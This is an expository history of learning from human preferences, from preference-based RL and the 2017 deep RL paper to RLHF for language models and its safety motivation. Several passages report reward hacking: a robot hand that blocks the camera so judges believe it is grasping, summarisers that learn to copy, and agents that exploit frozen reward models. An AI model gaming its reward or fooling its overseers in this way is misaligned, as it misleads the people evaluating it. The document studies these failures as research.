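| Policy learner | Takes the action with the highest predicted approval | Mainly evolutionary search | Picks the most probable policy | RL with limited updates | Deep RL (TRPO, A2C) | Adapted |
| Choice of questions | Trainer decides when to respond | Expected value of the winner | Disagreement between policies, or expected change in belief | New trajectory with the highest predicted reward | Disagreement between reward models | Adapted |
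| Source of judgements | Lay people and AI experts | Mostly programs | Program | Program | Contractors, researchers and programs | Adapted |
| Largest task | Tetris | Balancing a bicycle | Balancing a bicycle | Balancing a bicycle | Atari games from screen images | New |

The reward model changed most. A weighted sum can describe only simple relationships between features and reward, so a few researchers before 2017 had instead used decision trees or kernels, which judge a new state by its similarity to states already seen. According to Wirth and colleagues, kernels need more computation and scale poorly as the number of dimensions grows. Covering a space with ten reference points along each dimension takes 10,000 points for four dimensions and a million for six, and an Atari screen has thousands of pixels. The 2017 paper used a deep network, which learns its own features from the pixels.

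Using a large network created a new problem, because it can memorise a few hundred answers without learning anything general. Christiano and colleagues held back 1/e of the answers, about 37 percent, when training each reward model. They then adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A much lower loss on the training answers would have been a sign of memorising.

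For the simulated robots, the 2017 paper used TRPO, which limits how far each update can move the policy, as the algorithm in the 2016 paper did. Wirth and colleagues write in their survey that the two algorithms work similarly, except that TRPO uses deep networks. Both systems also collected new answers after every round of policy learning instead of waiting for the policy to stop improving.

The 2017 system borrowed and simplified an earlier idea for choosing which questions to ask. Christiano and colleagues credit a similar approach to Christian Daniel and colleagues, who in 2014 had asked people to rate trajectories whose value was uncertain. Wirth and colleagues measured uncertainty in their 2016 algorithm by drawing 100,000 candidate sets of weights, after discarding 100,000 warm-up draws. This would have been impractical for networks with very many weights, so the 2017 system used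 three networks to estimate uncertainty.

TAMER and several robot experiments had already relied on human judges. But the preference-based studies had not included a test in which people outside the research team gave hundreds or thousands of answers about a difficult task while the agent was learning.

### Clips that begin in different situations

Wirth and colleagues write in the survey that they know of no algorithm that can handle preferences between trajectories with different starting states, which conflicts directly with the 2017 system. They repeat this near the end as an important open issue. Different starting states make credit assignment difficult because the judge may be reacting to the situation instead of what the agent did. Most researchers had avoided the problem by starting every trajectory in the same state. The 2016 algorithm could include several starting states by adding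 an imaginary first state from which the agent moves at random to a real one, which satisfies the mathematics but does not make the judge's task any easier.

In the 2017 system, the two clips almost never began in the same state, and agents still learned from them. The survey's statement was therefore out of date when it appeared. It is also hard to reconcile with some older methods in the same survey. Those methods learned from comparisons between two states, which Wirth and colleagues treat as comparisons of very short trajectories.

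Christiano and colleagues had a practical reason for letting clips start in different states. Wilson's method needs a supply of sensible starting states and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. In a complex environment, the agent could never reach most states picked at random. Clips cut from what the agent has actually done avoid both requirements. This change did more than a larger network to make the method usable beyond small simulations.

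"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" handles clips that start in different situations by assuming that judges compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it spends upright. In clip A it stands for 15 steps, falls and lies still for 10. In clip B it lies on the floor for 15 steps, gets up and stands for 10. The totals are 15 and 10, so a judge who compares totals prefers A, and it doesn't matter that the robot was already standing when A began.

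Another judge might prefer B because the robot recovered well from a bad position. The algorithm would then raise the predicted reward of every step in B, including the 15 steps the robot spent on the floor. This judge is comparing each robot's performance with what one could expect from its starting position, much like the dog trainers in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues. Wirth and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could allow for such judgements by taking into account the expected value of each starting state, which the 2017 system did not do.

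One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues suspected that people judge clips by something closer to long-term value than to immediate reward, and asked whether the clips began in different states. A footnote in the conference version, missing from the preprint, confirms that they did. The instruction to pick the clip in which better things happen probably steered contractors towards comparing the clips' total reward. The assumption that they compared totals worked well enough in experiments with simulated robots and several games, but the researchers did not test how contractors treated a good recovery from a bad start.

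### What the 2017 researchers acknowledged

Christiano and colleagues write that earlier researchers had already explored learning from comparisons. They say that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as Akrour's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting answers closely follows Wilson's. They describe their key contribution as extending human feedback to deep RL and learning much more complex behaviour. The conference paper and the preprint, last revised in 2023, both contain these statements but describe the earlier work differently.

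The conference version says briefly that Akrour's method has people judge whole trajectories and "would require" about ten times as much human time per answer. The preprint adds that Akrour's group worked on small discrete tasks and on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, and used a reward that was linear in hand-coded features. The 2017 tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom or no hand-coded features. The term "hand-coded" fits Akrour's 2014 paper better than the 2012 paper, whose features came from automatic clustering.

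In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues also write that they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour but needed less than ten times as much human time. If a whole trajectory takes ten times as long to judge as a clip, the 700 clip comparisons for a simulated robot take as long as 70 trajectory comparisons. That is roughly two to five times the 15 to 30 comparisons in Akrour's larger experiments, so the claim holds for the simulated robots. For an Atari game, 5,500 clip comparisons take as long as 550 trajectory comparisons, or about 18 to 37 times as long as Akrour's. The comparison is also partly hypothetical because programs gave nearly all of Akrour's answers, so "would require" is the more accurate wording.

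The conference version says more bluntly that nobody had tested Wilson's method with real human feedback, which is correct for the 2012 paper. The preprint points out that the simulated judge followed the algorithm's own model, and says it is unclear whether the method could work with people or on complex tasks.

Only the preprint discusses COACH and the prosthetic arm controller at any length. Both learned from real people, but only while a person was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for an Atari agent, which needs thousands of hours of experience. TAMER did learn a model of its trainer, and they distinguish it from their own method mainly by its simpler tasks. The preprint also describes the 2017 method as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues. The framework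 treats learning a person's goal as a game in which human and robot both try to maximise the human's reward. In the 2017 system, the human can take part only by stating preferences.

### Was scaling only engineering?

Two of the three conference reviewers thought Christiano and colleagues had added little. One called the method a trivial extension of existing methods and saw no major difficulties in extending them. The other found it too similar to the 2016 algorithm and was less enthusiastic if the main advance was using a neural network and testing on harder tasks. The third recommended acceptance because the problem was important and the results were promising, and expected the paper to attract a lot of attention.

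The sceptical reviewers were partly right about the algorithm, since pairwise questions, short clips, a reward for each step and a loop that alternates between questions and learning all existed by 2016. Specialists could also foresee the step to deep RL. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues propose that future research use its recent successes to learn more complex policies, including ones that work directly from sensor data. Christiano and colleagues had already done this by the time the survey appeared, so the suggestion may date from its first draft.

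But the same survey is also the best evidence against calling the result trivial. Wirth and colleagues call the complexity of the learning problem the field's most substantial difficulty, and say that problems of scale still kept preference-based methods from more complex tasks. They had worked on these methods for years and would probably have taken the step themselves if it were easy. The endless Pong rallies that appeared when feedback came only at the start also count against the claim that there were no major difficulties. Rahtz's later reconstruction supports both sides, since it took months to get working but then learned Pong without several of the original refinements.

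Scaling was therefore mostly engineering, but it removed the obstacle that researchers considered the largest. The Atari experiments showed that, for tasks a person can judge from a short clip, comparisons could work without an expert first reducing the task to a few well-chosen features. Before 2017, a sceptic could reasonably have argued otherwise.

The 2017 system did not solve the other problems on the survey's list, and it gave up the German group's allowance for incomparable outcomes. When a person judges two outcomes incomparable, the system discards that answer, and it reduces everything else to one number. Wirth and colleagues note that no method based on a utility function could offer a set of different policies for such cases. They suggest learning several utility values side by side.

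They also wanted better ways to combine different kinds of feedback, such as starting from demonstrations and refining the result with preferences. Ibarz and colleagues did much the same in 2018. Their paper cites the survey and raises the same concern about human time, estimating that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour. In their Atari experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance. Agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye from preferences alone, but they could learn both games once a person had shown them where to explore.

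## From games to language: two routes to training text models on human judgements

Readers can usually tell a good summary from a bad one, but nobody has a formula for the difference, so writing is a natural task for learning from human feedback. University researchers were already using such feedback in their work on dialogue and translation when OpenAI turned to language in 2017, and the method OpenAI later used for ChatGPT combines ideas from both groups.

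An RL algorithm can treat writing as a sequence of actions. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the reward usually comes when the text is complete. At first, researchers mostly computed this reward automatically. BLEU scores a translation by counting how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation, and ROUGE does the same for summaries. Both need a human-written reference for every example, and they measure similarity to that reference rather than quality.

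### Translation with simulated and real readers

In an early dialogue project in 2012, Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues converted people's ratings of whole dialogues into pairwise preferences and estimated a reward function that explained them. Ordinary inverse RL assumes all its examples are equally good, but this version could also learn from poor ones. The researchers reported that it controlled a dialogue system better than the methods they compared it with.

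In Heidelberg, Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and colleagues worked on machine translation. A user of a translation service may react to the one translation they see, but can't judge the others the system could have produced. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machine, because a gambler only finds out what the chosen machine pays. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) describes how a system can learn from a score for a single translation. In *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback* (2016), Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues also let the system produce two outputs and learn from a judgement of which was better. Comparisons gave the fastest learning on both of their tasks, translation and finding noun phrases, although standard theory favoured another method. *Bandit Structured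 Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) extended the approach to neural networks. In all this work, a program simulated the user by comparing each output with a reference hidden from the system.

Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, made the simulated user more realistic. They treated a translation's BLEU score as an expert's true opinion, then distorted it by rounding it to a few grades, making it too harsh or too generous, and adding as much random variation as they had found in real people's ratings of 7,200 sentences. Their system learned with A2C, the algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games. With undistorted scores, training raised the average score from 38.3 to 41.1 for German to English and from 32.8 to 33.9 for Chinese to English. Realistic variation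 reduced these gains by about 30 percent, while harsh or generous scoring did little damage unless it was extreme.

In July 2017, Nguyen and colleagues called translation "a natural candidate problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback". Their paper came out a month after the preprint by Christiano and colleagues and did not cite it. Academic language researchers were therefore using the full phrase several years before the abbreviation RLHF became common.

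In the first attempt with real users, Kreutzer and others trained a translation system on 148,000 star ratings that customers of an online shop had given to about 70,000 translated product titles, but the system did not improve. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) therefore tested how to collect better ones. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Correcting for each rater's harshness raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28.

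Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted a neural reward model to each kind of feedback. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley-Terry formula from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. They started from a translation system trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs and improved it with RL on the predicted rewards.

| Training | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original system | 27.0 |
| Directly on the human ratings | 27.5 |
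| RL on a reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| RL on a reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |

The reward model roughly doubled the benefit of the same ratings because it could also score translations that nobody had rated. The experiment used most of the method later applied to language models, on a very small scale. But the reward models also learned from 90,000 automatically scored translations, which kept them from memorising the human answers, and the final test was also scored automatically. Training on full reference translations would have added up to 7 points. The advantage of ratings over comparisons is also uncertain, since the raters judged 800 items and the people comparing translations judged only 400.

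### Summaries and conversations

In 2018, a language processing group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz and Wirth had developed PbRL, applied the idea to summaries. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2018) described their method as PbRL and called it APRIL, the name that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had used in 2012 for a different algorithm. A user compares pairs of summaries of one set of documents. From 10 or 100 comparisons, the system fits a Bradley-Terry ranking of all possible summaries, and an RL algorithm then selects sentences to build a summary that ranks as high as possible.

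The Heidelberg method used each comparison for one update and then discarded it, and it needed hundreds of thousands of answers even from a simulated user who never made mistakes. Gao and colleagues fitted a ranking first, which let them use every answer many times. Most of their simulated users based their preferences on ROUGE, some with deliberate errors. The researchers also tested the method with real people, and it beat the Heidelberg method in both settings. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019) also reported in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* that users found it easy to give reliable preferences. But the system had to start again with each new set of documents, so it could not become a general summariser.

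*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) removed this limit. It used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, in which five people had rated each summary. Only about 40 percent of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were also good according to the raters, so an RL algorithm that maximises ROUGE often learns from summaries that people don't consider good.

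Böhm and colleagues trained one reward model to predict each rating directly and another on comparisons, turning the ratings of each article's five summaries into ten pairs. The comparison model was generally better. Kreutzer and colleagues had found the opposite, but their ratings and comparisons were collected separately, whereas Böhm and colleagues derived both from the same ratings. In a final test, people rated summaries from systems trained on the learned reward above those from systems trained on ROUGE and those from the best supervised systems.

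All these methods interrupt people to ask for a judgement. Natasha Jaques and colleagues avoided this in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) by inferring preferences from what people said in recorded conversations with a chatbot. A reply earned a high reward if it drew a positive response. A model trained on a fixed set of conversations may drift into strange language that no recorded response can correct, so they penalised the chatbot for moving away from the language model it had started as. Jaques and others had introduced this technique in 2017 for a model that composed music. Chatbots trained with the penalty kept to plausible language but became more polite, supportive and cheerful. The people who talked to them rated them significantly higher than chatbots trained without it.

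### OpenAI moves to language

Christiano regarded language as the most important setting for research on human feedback. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls building a prototype with Alec Radford in mid-2017. The prototype used LSTMs, a type of neural network that language researchers soon abandoned for the transformer, and it "didn't look promising enough to scale up". Christiano had hoped to complete a language version in the first half of 2018, but it took until 2019. By then Geoffrey Irving had joined OpenAI and started a larger team, which had to build its software while others at the company were developing the language model GPT-2.

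In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and chose the best. Judges preferred the model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original in 88 percent of cases for tone and 86 percent for description. The researchers also trained a model on an automatic measure of tone learned from product reviews. Judges preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77 percent of the time.

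An earlier version of the experiment had asked for scores from 1 to 10. Good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed, much as TAMER's trainers raised their standards. This may help reconcile OpenAI's preference for comparisons with the Heidelberg results, because Kreutzer's raters judged one fixed set of translations and the researchers could correct for each rater's habits afterwards.

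Summarisation went less well. After 60,000 labels, the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96 percent of the Reddit tests and 84 percent of the news tests, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better.

Ziegler and colleagues traced the problem to the labelling. Their instructions told labellers to mark down inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying. The untrained model usually got facts wrong except when it copied, and only 6 of 30 summaries were accurate in each of two small checks. Labellers who followed the instructions therefore rewarded copying from the beginning. Copied sentences were also quick to verify, which gave labellers in a hurry another reason to choose them. Because the labels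 arrived while the model was training, the reward model might already have learned from a careless labeller's answers by the time the quality checks identified that person. The finished model was accurate in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, but it had learned to copy, which the researchers had not wanted.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed the labelling more than the algorithm. They collected judgements in large batches between rounds of training, gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. In 61 percent of cases, judges preferred the new summaries of Reddit posts to those written by the original posters. For a model ten times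 as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

Some of this advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their score by about 5 percentage points. The comparison with imitation is also not quite fair, because the labels took thousands of hours of work and the researchers lacked the resources to put the same effort into collecting better summaries to imitate.

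In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method from summaries to almost any written request, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's answers, four to nine at a time. Each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, so the 33,000 prompts used for this step yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

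Much of this improvement came from imitating the contractors' answers, before any RL. RL helped further, since labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time over a version trained only by imitation. Christiano nevertheless wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that, for commercial purposes, imitation "works nearly as well".

Some of OpenAI's researchers, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown from the 2017 paper, had meanwhile left to found Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers and picked the more harmful of two. A reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both could learn to help with ordinary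 requests and decline dangerous ones. Bai and colleagues also improved their results by updating the models about once a week with comparisons of the latest versions' answers. The Atari system had also kept collecting human judgements during training.

| Study | Largest model | Human labels | When people gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million parameters | 5,000 for each style task, 60,000 for each summary task | Before RL for style, throughout it for summaries |
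| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion | About 65,000 comparisons | In batches between rounds |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Mostly before RL |
| Bai and colleagues | 52 billion | About 162,000 comparisons | Before RL, then weekly |

### The common recipe

By 2022 the method had settled into three steps. First, supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model to imitate good answers. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt, and researchers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is a language model whose last layer produces a single number instead of a next word, and it learns through the same Bradley-Terry formula as the 2017 reward model. Third, an RL algorithm adjusts the language model to earn a high reward. OpenAI used PPO, which it had published in 2017 and which, like TRPO, limits the size of each policy update.

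The reward in the third step has two parts:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have given it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaging the logarithm over many answers gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

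Suppose the reward model gives an ordinary answer 2.0 and a bizarre one 2.5. The model in training gives the ordinary answer with probability 0.02, twice the original model's probability, and the bizarre answer with probability 0.01, 100 million times the original model's. With β at 0.1, the penalties are 0.07 and 1.84, which leaves the ordinary answer with a total of 1.93 and the bizarre one with 0.66. With β at 0.03, the totals are nearly equal, at 1.98 and 1.95. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

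The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for text similar to what people have judged. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties. At first, judges liked the summaries better as the models moved further from the original model, but later the summaries got worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same kind of reward hacking in Atari games.

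A programming mistake at OpenAI showed how well the penalty preserves fluent language. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, but the same error also changed the penalty so that it still favoured natural text. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, so the model learned to answer every prompt with sexually explicit text in good English. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

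Some systems changed the recipe. Bai and colleagues skipped the human-written answers and trained their model to behave as if it had just read a prompt with examples of a good assistant. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary next-word training into the RL stage because InstructGPT had become worse at some standard language tests.

The parts of the recipe have different origins:

- **The supervised start** was normal practice in academic work on translation. Both the Maryland and the Heidelberg researchers trained their systems on reference translations before they used any feedback. OpenAI's addition was to pay people to write answers to a wide range of requests.
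- **The deep reward model fitted to comparisons** came from the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Kreutzer and colleagues applied it to text a year before OpenAI did, and Böhm and colleagues published their version in the same month as Ziegler.
- **The penalty** came from Jaques and colleagues. It also has a relative in PbRL. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best possible policy under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 2016 algorithm by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann updated its policy with an expression of the same form, but it stayed close to the policy of the previous round and not to a fixed original.
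- **The scale** came from the companies. No university group in this history trained a model with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of fresh human comparisons.

Language also removed the problem of clips that begin in different situations, because two answers to the same prompt have the same starting point. Ouyang and colleagues describe their setting as a bandit environment, the term the Heidelberg group had used for translation.

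### Whom the company papers cite

The OpenAI papers cite academic language research, though each cites less than the one before. Ziegler and colleagues discuss the work of Nguyen, Kreutzer, Gao and Jaques, credit Jaques with the penalty, and describe Böhm's paper as concurrent. They also write that researchers had so far combined deep learning with rewards learned from people only in fairly simple simulated environments. That seems inconsistent with the 2018 translation experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues, which they cite a few paragraphs later. They mention a long history of learning rewards from people, but cite nothing by Knox and Stone, Akrour, Fürnkranz, Wirth or Sokolov.

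Stiennon and colleagues say their approach builds on Böhm's and Ziegler's papers. They trace their method of fitting the reward model to research on ranking search results, some of it based on users' clicks. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues covered most of the academic language work in one sentence, which lists studies of dialogue, translation and other tasks as an influence. In their related work section, Bai and colleagues discuss InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA but none of the university experiments with human feedback on translation or summaries.

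The academics also read OpenAI's work, and Kreutzer and Gao both cited Christiano in 2018. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), Kreutzer, Riezler and Carolin Lawrence objected that nobody had evaluated how reliable the pairwise preferences in OpenAI's studies were. This was too harsh on the language papers, since both Ziegler and Stiennon had published rates of agreement. But Ziegler's rates were low. An OpenAI researcher and a labeller picked the same best text out of four only about 40 percent of the time, when chance would give 25 percent. Such disagreement can lead to problems like the copied summaries.

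### Human comparisons and newer training signals

Since 2022, developers have found replacements for each part of the recipe. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or an RL stage, though someone still has to make the comparisons. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness, with an AI model making the comparisons instead of people. AI feedback is much cheaper and spares people from reading harmful text, but the model being trained can learn to exploit any faults in the AI model's judgements.

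Automatically checked rewards use no human judgements. A program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, largely in this way. Programs also computed the earlier BLEU and ROUGE rewards, but those counted shared words, and a bad answer can score well on such a count much more easily than it can pass a test of correctness. The method only works where a program can test for success. For general requests, DeepSeek still used reward models meant to capture human preferences.

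Developers also combine these methods. In 2024, Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained the open model Tülu 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation on comparisons made mostly by another AI model, and finally RL on checked answers. In 2026, human comparisons are therefore one training signal among several. They matter most for qualities that no program can verify, such as tone, helpfulness and good judgement, and as a standard for checking AI judges.

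## What the safety purpose added

Two safety teams built the 2017 system, but a stated purpose doesn't always affect researchers' work. The wish to make AI safe could have influenced which problem the teams chose, how they designed the system, which failures they looked for and what they worked on next. Its influence is easiest to see in the later work and hardest to see in the design.

### The choice of problem

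Christiano began writing about learning from human evaluation in 2015, on a blog about "AI control", an earlier name for AI alignment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, supported the blog with a grant. In *Research directions in AI control*, Christiano listed four promising topics, one of which was using human feedback efficiently. Christiano later told the interviewer Daniel Filan that an AI system is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and estimated that the risk of failing to align AI makes humanity's future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation.

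Another post, *Efficient feedback*, uses the example of a system that answers questions. Usually people write sample answers and the system learns to reproduce them. Christiano objected that such a system gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the human one. It also can't learn to outperform people on subjects that are easy for it, or to answer "I don't know" where a person would know the answer. Having people score the system's own answers avoids these problems, but it takes a lot of human work because the answers change as the system improves and people have to keep scoring them.

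One of Christiano's suggestions was to train an evaluator to predict the scores, and to use its predictions to train the question-answering system while the evaluator was still learning. He added that comparisons might work better than scores, because people may want to become stricter as the system improves, and that people should spend their time on the most informative cases. This is close to an outline of the 2017 system, and his example is closer to InstructGPT than to Atari games. However, the French group had already published algorithms that fitted a value function to comparisons and chose informative questions. Christiano named semi-supervised and active learning as the neighbouring fields and did not mention TAMER or PbRL. He may have arrived at the idea independently, but a blog post with so few references is weak evidence of what he had read.

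Christiano wanted feedback to take less human effort, but for different reasons from the academics. Knox and Stone wanted people who cannot program to be able to teach an agent, and the German group wanted to avoid arbitrary numbers in medical rewards. Christiano thought that AI systems would be easier to control if people were more involved in training them. Methods that need a lot of human effort are at a disadvantage against methods that need less, so reducing the effort makes the safer methods more competitive. The effort required was also holding up experiments on AI control.

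The methods also had to be scalable. *A possible stance for AI control research* defines this as continuing to work at least as well when AI becomes more capable, and urges researchers to try such methods on present-day systems. *Scalable AI control* rules out techniques that will eventually break down or need constant innovation to keep up. This criterion gives researchers a reason to test human feedback on the most capable learning systems available, which in 2017 included deep RL. But researchers interested only in performance had reasons to do the same, and the survey by Wirth and colleagues recommended deep RL for learning more complex policies.

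*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, named the problem "scalable oversight". Its example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot would satisfy a user who spent a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody can spend that long on every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it may learn to satisfy them by hiding the dirt.

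Amodei and colleagues propose a form of RL in which the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its steps or attempts but has to do well on all of them. One way to do this is to train a model that predicts the missing rewards. They credit Christian Daniel and colleagues with studying a version of this with human feedback in 2014, and say that their discussion draws heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog. The experiments they suggest resemble a plan for the 2017 paper.

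| Suggested in 2016 | Done in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole or swing up a pendulum, with the reward visible in a random 10 percent of attempts | Eight simulated robotics tasks, including two pendulums, learned from comparisons |
| Play Atari games using a few requested rewards, with or without the score on the screen | Seven Atari games learned from comparisons, with the score blacked out |
| Learn a task with a more complex reward, such as robot locomotion, from a person's feedback | Locomotion, a backflip and two other new behaviours learned from human comparisons |

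In the simplest version of the Atari proposal, the agent would use the on-screen score as an easily obtained signal and check it against a few real rewards. Christiano and colleagues covered the score, so their agents depended entirely on the judges' answers. This tested human feedback more strictly, but it did not address when an agent can rely on an easily obtained signal.

Amodei and colleagues expected progress on the problem to be useful for RL "independent of its relevance to safety", and thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. Christiano and colleagues do invoke it briefly in the introduction to the 2017 paper, where they connect the difficulty of writing rewards with concerns about misaligned AI and cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell about the fear of "supersmart robots", and *Concrete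 Problems in AI Safety*. They end the paper with the hope that powerful RL systems will serve complex human values instead of simple goals.

The academic groups had already described the same difficulty in their work on swarm robots and chemotherapy, so the safety purpose did not lead the researchers to a new problem. It made the problem seem more important and gave them an extra reason to tackle it in the strongest learning systems of the time.

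### The design

The 2017 paper sets four requirements. People should only need to recognise good behaviour, not demonstrate it. Non-experts should be able to teach the agent, the method should scale to large problems, and it should use little feedback. Akrour and colleagues had already relied on a judge who could recognise progress without knowing how to achieve it, Knox and Stone had recruited trainers with no background in computer science, and APRIL had limited the number of questions. Only the requirement to scale went clearly beyond earlier work.

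Safety gives another reason to ask people only to recognise good results. If AI systems become better than people at a task, nobody will be able to demonstrate it at that level, but people may still be able to tell good results from bad ones. This works only up to a point. The Future of Life Institute's *Supervising AI Growth*, a profile of Christiano's project, gives the example of a person who criticises a chess computer's move and later realises that the computer was right.

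The decision to use human judges affected the experiments more than any of the four requirements did. Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and at first considered using simulated feedback, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Amodei, then Christiano's manager, argued that starting with people would be more compelling. Nearly all the earlier studies of comparisons had used simulated judges.

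Amodei's advice led to some of the paper's most informative results, such as the differences between human and simulated answers in Enduro and Qbert. But according to Christiano, the reason for the advice was to be more persuasive, and a manager with no interest in safety might have given the same advice.

The 2017 experiments also tested only the easier half of scalable oversight. In the office-cleaning example a judgement takes hours, whereas the contractors needed three to five seconds. At two hours per judgement, the five hours it took to label one Atari game would have been enough for only two. The experiments showed that a few thousand quick judgements can train a deep RL agent, but not what to do when every good judgement is slow or when people can't judge the result at all.

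### The search for failures

In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a serious failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to block the camera's view of it instead. People were judging the robot from camera images, and from that angle the hand appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the image to help the judges estimate depth.

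In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained on occasional but reliable approval would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because doing so would break the link between the easily obtained signal and the user's real opinion. With the robot hand, the person's opinion was itself wrong, so more judgements of the same kind would have reinforced the trick. The researchers had to improve what the judges could see instead.

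Ibarz and colleagues looked for failures more systematically in their 2018 study. An agent trained on human answers can play badly for four reasons: the reward model doesn't fit the answers, the agent fails to earn the predicted reward, the judges make mistakes, or the judges want something different from what the game's score rewards. With simulated labels that follow the score exactly, only the first two are possible. The researchers plotted predicted reward against true reward over 25 and 1,000 steps. With simulated labels, the two matched well enough to rule out the first cause in most games. The researchers also added errors to simulated labels to see how much damage mistakes alone would do.

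These tests gave different explanations for different games. In Qbert, the human answers did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but the predicted reward still matched the score well over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the problem came partly from the judges' dislike of deaths and partly from the game's high sensitivity to labelling mistakes. In games that need exploration, judges favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, useless behaviour.

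Ibarz and colleagues also tested frozen reward models, and agents in three games found loopholes in them. They compared live feedback to adversarial training, in which a system learns from examples that fooled it. Once an agent exploits a loophole often enough, clips of it reach the judge, who marks them down. Even with live feedback, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

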